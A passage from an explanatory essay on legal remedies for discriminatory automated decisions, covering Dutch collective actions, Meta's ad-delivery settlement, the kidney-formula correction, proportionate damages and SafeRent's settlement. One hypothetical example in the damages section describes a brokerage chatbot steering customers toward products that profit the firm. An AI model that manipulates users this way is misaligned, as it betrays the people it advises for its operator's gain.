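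The best evidence comes from an official evaluation of the Dutch act. Rijnhout, Arons and colleagues (2025), in *Five years of WAMCA*, studied all 95 collective actions registered between January 2020 and April 2025, held six focus groups and surveyed lawyers, judges and others. The researchers found that the average number of cases seemed to have fallen since the act began, and they found no sign that it was attracting foreign claimants. But no court had made a final award of collective damages. Mondaq's *5 years of Dutch class actions under the WAMCA* takes the figures to mean that the act has prevented an American-style claims culture. One would also expect these figures if the act were keeping out good claims along with bad ones.

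Cases that sought no damages did better. Courts apply a lighter test to them if they have a non-commercial purpose and very little money is at stake. Courts had allowed 25 cases to proceed under this test, compared with 10 ordinary cases. Among cases that had gone beyond urgent interim proceedings, 55 per cent of those under the lighter test had finished, compared with 21 per cent of the rest.

Much of the delay comes from the safeguards. The professionals whom Rijnhout and colleagues consulted said that deciding whether an ordinary case could go ahead took so long that it removed the incentive to settle. BEUC puts the average wait for a first decision on admissibility at 554 days. In that time, the housing company would make about 550 more excess refusals in group B at its present rate. BEUC contrasts the 554-day average with Latvia, where a judge must decide within ten days whether to accept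 a claim.

Rijnhout and colleagues suggest certifying established organisations once, so that parties do not argue about their finances and governance again in each new case. They also found wide agreement that counting supporters works badly in public-interest cases, which may concern minorities or people with no voice. They recommend asking instead whether an organisation is suited to defend the interest at stake. A tenants' group with a record of work on credit scoring could pass that test when bringing a case on behalf of people with short credit histories, even if none of them had heard of the group.

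## Correcting the rule and repairing past decisions

If the tenants' association wins its case or the housing company settles, the company has to change the rule for next year's applicants, and somebody has to decide what it owes the people it has already refused. Either can happen without the other. The Dutch court that struck down SyRI did only the first, and a company could pay for its past refusals but keep refusing people under the same rule.

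### Four ways to change the rule

The company could hand the decisions back to its staff, lower the threshold, replace the model with another that predicts the same thing, or change what the model predicts. For the first option, the table shows what would happen if staff decided as they did for the random sample of 1,000 applicants. The replacement model, with a lower threshold, passes 70 per cent of group A and 56 per cent of group B.

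| Change | Pass rate, A and B | Impact ratio | Excess refusals in B | Extra people passing, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% and 42% | 0.70 | 360 | – |
| Staff decide | 60% and 52% | 0.87 | 160 | 0 and 200 |
| Old model, threshold of 560 | 70% and 53% | 0.76 | 340 | 800 and 220 |
| Replacement model, lower cut-off | 70% and 56% | 0.80 | 280 | 800 and 280 |
| Threshold of 600, predicting only unpaid rent | 62% and 57% | 0.92 | 100 | 160 and 300 |

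A company that treats the four-fifths rule as a pass mark would probably choose the replacement model. But 800 of the 1,080 extra people who pass under it are in group A, and group B still has 280 excess refusals. Changing the target reduces the disparity far more, while letting through fewer than half as many extra people.

Stopping use of the model is the quickest change, and the safest when nobody can say what is wrong with it. But the company must then pay people to read 10,000 applications, and those people may have prejudices of their own. Stopping can also create a backlog, as in Arkansas, where a queue of almost 2,400 applicants built up while the state was barred from using its home-care algorithm.

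The extra approvals also cost money, which the company pays at first. Among its 10,000 earlier tenants, a threshold of 560 would have let in 60 more people who left rent unpaid than a threshold of 600. The company may then raise rents or deposits, which passes the cost on to all its tenants, including those in group B.

If flats are scarce, any extra homes for group B come from group A. Under the replacement model 6,720 people pass, but suppose the company has only 5,640 flats, the number it let before. If it draws lots, about 4,700 flats go to group A and 940 to group B, a shift of 100 homes from group A to group B compared with the old rule. If the company instead offers flats to the highest scorers first, lowering the cut-off doesn't change who gets one.

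### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

In an American disparate-impact case, a company with a good business reason for its rule may still lose if the claimant can identify a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a practice that would serve the same purpose with a smaller disparity. In Europe and Britain, a company will struggle to justify its rule as proportionate if a milder one would achieve the same aim.

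Predicting only unpaid rent looks like such an alternative. The company would spend about £13,200 a year chasing 330 more late payers, but it would have 30 fewer tenants who never pay. If each tenant who never pays costs the company £1,000, it would save £30,000 and come out £16,800 ahead. If the alternative had instead left the company £16,800 worse off, a court would have had to decide how much a business must spend to reduce a disparity, and the statutes don't specify an amount.

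The software firm can also search for alternative models without changing the target. It trains several hundred models, varying the inputs and the training data, and discards those that predict less well than the current one. From those that remain, it chooses the model with the smallest disparity. Model multiplicity makes it likely that some of the remaining models will be better for group B. The legal scholar Pauline Kim, the computer scientist Emily Black and their co-authors have therefore argued that lenders, landlords and employers should have a legal duty to search for such models. In American courts, the claimant normally has to prove that an alternative exists, but seldom has the data or the model needed to do so.

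Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas have used mathematics to examine the limits of such a search. One limit is that a model can look better by chance. Suppose the firm tries 100 models on 1,000 old applications, 200 of them from group B, and every model would pass 42 per cent of group B in the long run. The best of them might well pass 48 per cent of those 200 people, but the improvement would vanish with the next year's applicants. The firm therefore has to test its chosen model on records that were not used in the search. Laufer and his co-authors conclude that no purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory model is adequate, and that the legal test has to depend on what was reasonable.

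They also found that an efficient search for the best possible model can be infeasible, but they consider this a weak limit. A firm that cannot find the best model may still find a much better one. The housing company is limited more by its choice to predict late rent. Even a perfect prediction of late rent would give an impact ratio of only 0.79, so a diligent search among models of late rent could still miss the most important alternative, which is a different target. The search should also account for people outside groups A and B, because a model could improve group B's pass rate by penalizing short credit histories more heavily.

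### Meta's housing advertisements

The US government supervised Meta's change to its housing advertisement system in unusual detail. In June 2022 it accused Meta of discriminating in housing advertisements on Facebook, partly by using algorithms that relied on protected characteristics to choose who saw them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's summary of the case, Meta settled within days and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum at the time. Meta denied liability but agreed to stop using a tool called Special Ad Audience for housing advertisements and to build a new delivery system. The settlement paid nothing to people who had missed the advertisements.

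Facebook runs an auction each time it could show someone an advertisement, and Meta's software usually sets the bids. The new Variance Reduction System checks who has seen a housing advertisement so far and raises or lowers later bids to bring the audience closer to the eligible audience, the users who fit the advertiser's criteria. The settlement's measure of the remaining gap is "variance". If women make up 50 per cent of the eligible audience, weighted by how many advertisements they normally see, and receive 60 per cent of an advertisement's showings, its variance by sex is 10 per cent.

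From the end of 2023, Meta had to keep variance by sex to no more than 10 per cent for 91.7 per cent of advertisements shown more than 1,000 times, and variance by estimated race to the same limit for 81 per cent of them. For May to August 2024, Guidehouse, the consultancy that checked the results, reported 95.1 per cent for sex and 85.5 per cent for estimated race. It concluded in its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) that Meta had met every target.

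The outside evidence is less favourable. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, bought 36 pairs of identical advertisements for things such as golf, hair products and university courses. They labelled one of each pair as housing, which switched the new system on. In all 18 pairs tested for race, variance by race exceeded 10 per cent without the system and fell below 10 per cent with it. But the advertisements labelled as housing reached 9.82 per cent fewer people on average, and advertisers paid 12.02 per cent more to reach each person.

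Part of this was levelling down, which means achieving equality by making the better-off group worse off. In four of six tests with the hair-product advertisement, fewer people in both groups saw it. The housing company could do the same by cutting group A's pass rate to 42 per cent. Its impact ratio would then be a perfect 1.00, but it would refuse another 1,440 people in group A, and nobody in group B would be better off.

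The settlement's measure allows this because it counts showings rather than people. An advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as evenly split by sex. The targets also count a tiny advertisement the same as a huge one. Imana and colleagues used the sizes of political advertisements as a guide and calculated that Meta could meet the 81 per cent target while exempting the largest 19 per cent of advertisements, which would account for 78.9 per cent of all showings. They do not show that Meta did so.

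They also tried an alternative that splits the advertiser's budget instead of adjusting bids. It reached more people in every group than Meta's system and cost advertisers less. The experiments were small, with $20 spent on each advertisement, so the method may behave differently at Meta's scale. Still, the results suggest that reach fell because of Meta's design, and that making an audience fairer does not have to reduce reach.

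Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) set out a plan to extend the system to job and credit advertisements, which the settlement's targets did not cover. Without the system, Black users made up 60 to 65 per cent of the audience for the hair-product advertisement that Imana and colleagues tested. That share fell to about 43 to 44 per cent when the researchers labelled the advertisement as housing, but only to 55 to 60 per cent when they labelled it as a job or credit advertisement. The voluntary extension seems to have been much weaker than the court-enforced version for housing.

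The court's supervision was temporary. The agreement ended on 27 June 2026, the date set in a letter to the judge from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023), and it no longer obliges Meta to meet the targets or report on them.

### Deciding old cases again

The most direct repair for people the old rule refused is to apply the corrected rule to them. The housing company still has their applications, and its software could rescore all 4,360 in minutes. Another lawful model might pick out different people, but everyone refused last year would at least face the same test as next year's applicants. Deciding what to offer those who pass is harder, because other tenants now live in the flats. The company could put these applicants first in line for the next vacancies, but new applicants would then wait longer because of a mistake they had no part in.

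American transplant programmes faced this problem with a clinical formula that did not use AI. Doctors use a blood test to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work. Patients not yet on dialysis could start building up waiting time for a transplant only when the estimate fell to 20 or below. Several common formulas raised the estimate for Black patients, and one multiplied it by 1.159. Under that formula, a Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 got 20.9 and could not start building up time, while a white patient with the same blood test result, age and sex could.

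The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which makes the rules for the national waiting list, banned the race-based formulas for this purpose in 2022. It gave transplant programmes a year from January 2023 to find the Black candidates whom the formulas had held back and apply to restore their lost waiting time. By mid-March 2024, according to the United Network for Organ Sharing, which ran the list, more than 14,300 people had gained an average of two years of waiting time. More than 2,800 of them had since received a transplant, although some would have received one anyway.

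The correction worked well because the fault was a single multiplier. Once a programme found an old test result, it could remove the multiplier and see exactly when the patient should have qualified, without estimating probabilities. The programmes also had to search for these results, so patients did not have to discover the error themselves. But the correction could not help people who had died, and it did little for those who had no old test on file or whose doctors had never referred them for a transplant.

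The correction also produced no extra kidneys, so every patient who moved up the list moved someone else down. Those who moved down had been ahead partly because the formula kept others from joining the list. That is a good answer to the complaint that the correction was unfair to them, though it is probably not much comfort to someone on dialysis.

### Paying when nobody knows who lost

The housing company can find out who passes a new rule, but a court awarding damages may ask who would have passed if the old rule had been lawful. For group B, the evidence may show only that 360 of the 1,160 refusals were excess. Suppose each excess refusal cost the applicant £2,000 in moving expenses and higher rent elsewhere.

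| Method | Each of the 1,160 receives | The company pays |
|---|---|---|
| Pay only those who were more likely than not harmed | Nothing | Nothing |
| Pay everyone equally, in full | £2,000 | £2,320,000 |
| Pay in proportion to the chance of harm | About £621 | £720,000 |

Under the third method, proportionate damages, the company pays for the harm it did and the group shares the money. The law professor David Rosenberg proposed this for mass injury cases in the 1980s, and legal scholars have since applied it to AI. Their example is a brokerage firm whose chatbot steers customers towards products that earn the firm more. The chatbot recommends these products to 5,000 people, when an honest one would have recommended them to 4,000. Nobody can tell which 1,000 customers it steered wrongly, partly because it might give the same customer a different answer on another day. The court works out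 what 1,000 customers would have lost and gives each of the 5,000 a fifth of an individual's loss. For group B, the share is about 31 per cent.

Better evidence can make the shares less crude. Suppose an expert shows that 240 of the excess refusals were among the 400 people who scored just below 600, and the other 120 were among the remaining 760. The first group would then receive £1,200 each and the second about £316 each. The company would still pay £720,000 in total.

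One objection is that this pays almost everybody the wrong amount. Someone who lost £2,000 gets £621, and so do 800 people the company would have refused anyway. Damages are traditionally meant to make a wrongdoer restore what it took from a particular victim, and on that view a payment to someone it never harmed isn't compensation. Defenders of the usual standard of proof add that it treats the two sides as equals, since each bears the risk of a mistaken verdict.

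That defence is reasonable when the mistakes in different cases roughly cancel out, but in group B's case they all favour the company. The company could use the same rule for ten years, cause 3,600 excess refusals and never owe anything, because each applicant's chance of having been harmed would stay at 31 per cent. With a larger disparity, it would have to pay everyone in full, and so pay for more harm than it did. Proportionate damages avoid both results, and most people in group B would presumably prefer £621 to nothing.

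Courts have mostly refused to award damages this way. In *Fairness and Uncertainty in Torts*, Bregant and Dillof write that paying by probability is arguably a deeper break with earlier law than comparative fault, the reform that let people who were partly to blame for an accident recover part of their losses. Judge Robert Parker tried something similar in Texas in the 1990s, when he faced 2,298 separate damages trials over asbestos. He held trials for a sample of 160 and used the average awards for the rest. An appeals court overturned the plan in 1998, partly because state law required proof of what had caused each person's illness.

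The Supreme Court took the same position in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*. A lower court had suggested trying a sample of the women's claims and applying the results to the rest. *Artificially Intelligent Class Actions* recounts that the justices dismissed this as "Trial by Formula" and found that it broke the class action rules and denied due process. They held that Wal-Mart was entitled to defend itself against each woman's claim. The Court was slightly less strict in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), where it let workers at a meat plant use average times for putting on protective gear, because each of them could have relied on the same averages when suing alone.

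In medical cases, some courts already treat a lost chance of survival as an injury. If a late diagnosis cuts a patient's chance from 40 to 25 per cent, they award part of the full damages. Gentry, in *Damned Causation*, thinks such doctrines worsen judges' misunderstanding of probability. But she also argues that the usual arbitrary rules about statistics weaken deterrence and can leave whole categories of injury without a remedy. A legislature could settle the matter for automated decisions by writing proportionate damages into the law.

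### SafeRent's equal shares

Parties to a settlement can divide money in ways a court could not impose after a trial, provided a judge finds the result fair. SafeRent Solutions sells American landlords a tenant-screening score much like the housing company's. Mary Louis and Monica Douglas sued SafeRent in May 2022 on behalf of applicants in Massachusetts who used public housing vouchers, which pay part of a tenant's rent. They alleged that the score discriminated against voucher holders, and against Black and Hispanic voucher holders in particular.

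SafeRent argued that it only supplied a score and left the decision to landlords, according to Fortune (2024). The Justice Department supported the applicants, arguing that the score played a role in access to housing. In July 2023 the judge let the discrimination claims continue, and the two sides agreed on settlement terms in March 2024. SafeRent denied any wrongdoing.

Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), SafeRent would pay up to $2.275 million. Up to $1.1 million of this was for the lawyers, and $1.175 million was for the class, minus administration costs and up to $10,000 for each of the two women. Everyone with a valid claim would get an equal share, or one and a half if they belonged to both the voucher class and the race class. Claimants did not have to prove that a better score would have got them a flat.

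This resembles proportionate damages, except that the parties negotiated the total instead of calculating it from the number of excess refusals. The more people who claimed, the less each would get. In the agreement's example, 800 claimants split $1 million, receiving $1,000 or $1,500 each. Class members who neither claimed nor opted out within 90 days got nothing and still lost their right to sue.

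SafeRent also agreed to change its product for five years. Landlords who use its model for affordable housing no longer receive a score or a recommendation to accept or decline, only the underlying records. Those who use its other models must certify that the applicant has no voucher before seeing a score. SafeRent can use a new score for voucher holders only if an outside body, initially the National Fair Housing Alliance, has found it valid for them. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) keeps the case under the court's supervision for five years after SafeRent confirms the changes, so by its terms until at least 2029.

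Withholding the score for voucher holders is closer to ending the model's use than to fixing it. SafeRent did not have to change the score for other applicants, including Black and Hispanic applicants without vouchers. Landlords can still see a voucher holder's ordinary credit score and refuse her because of it. The agreement sets no target for how many voucher holders landlords accept, so SafeRent could follow every term without making it easier for voucher holders to find a home.

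### Keeping the correction in place

The simplest check is whether the company has changed the settings it promised to change. Somebody outside the company should also measure what happens to applicants, because the new rule may not work as expected. They should report the total number of people accepted as well as the impact ratio, because the ratio can improve through levelling down, where the company simply accepts fewer people from the favoured group.

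Guidehouse checked Meta's reports every four months. It could not see individual users' records, so it invented 10 million users and 10,000 housing advertisements to test Meta's calculations. It then recomputed the real results from totals that Meta supplied. This could catch arithmetic mistakes, but Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse had limited means of verifying the totals and received no information about costs. They recommend adding test advertisements like their own, which any ordinary advertiser can buy. Publishing compliance information also matters, and by January 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination* (2025) had gone a year without an update.

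Frequent checks on small samples raise false alarms. Suppose the housing company now predicts only unpaid rent, its true pass rates are 62 and 57 per cent, and a gap of more than eight percentage points triggers an investigation. It receives about 830 applications a month, roughly 170 of them from group B. By chance alone, the gap would exceed eight points in about one month in four. The gap measured over a year would exceed eight points less than 1 per cent of the time, but waiting for annual results could leave a bad rule in use all year. A sensible agreement would use the monthly figure as a reason to look more closely and impose penalties only on the combined results from several months.

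Updates to the model need a different test, because the company can check them before they affect anyone. It should run the same few thousand past applications through the old and new versions and compare how many people in each group pass. Because the applicants are the same, any difference comes from the update. The monitor should choose the applications and replace them regularly, so that the software firm cannot tune its model to pass the test. The company should repeat the test for any new threshold, data source or supplier.

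An agreement also has to say what happens if the rule fails a test. For example, the company might have to go back to the previous version within a week and rescore everyone refused in the meantime. Without a term like that, the applicants' lawyers may have to return to court, as the lawyers for ICE detainees in New York did three years after their settlement. A fixed end date for monitoring is also risky, because the software firm may release a new model the month after monitoring stops. It would be safer to continue monitoring until the rule has met its targets for two years and through at least one major update.
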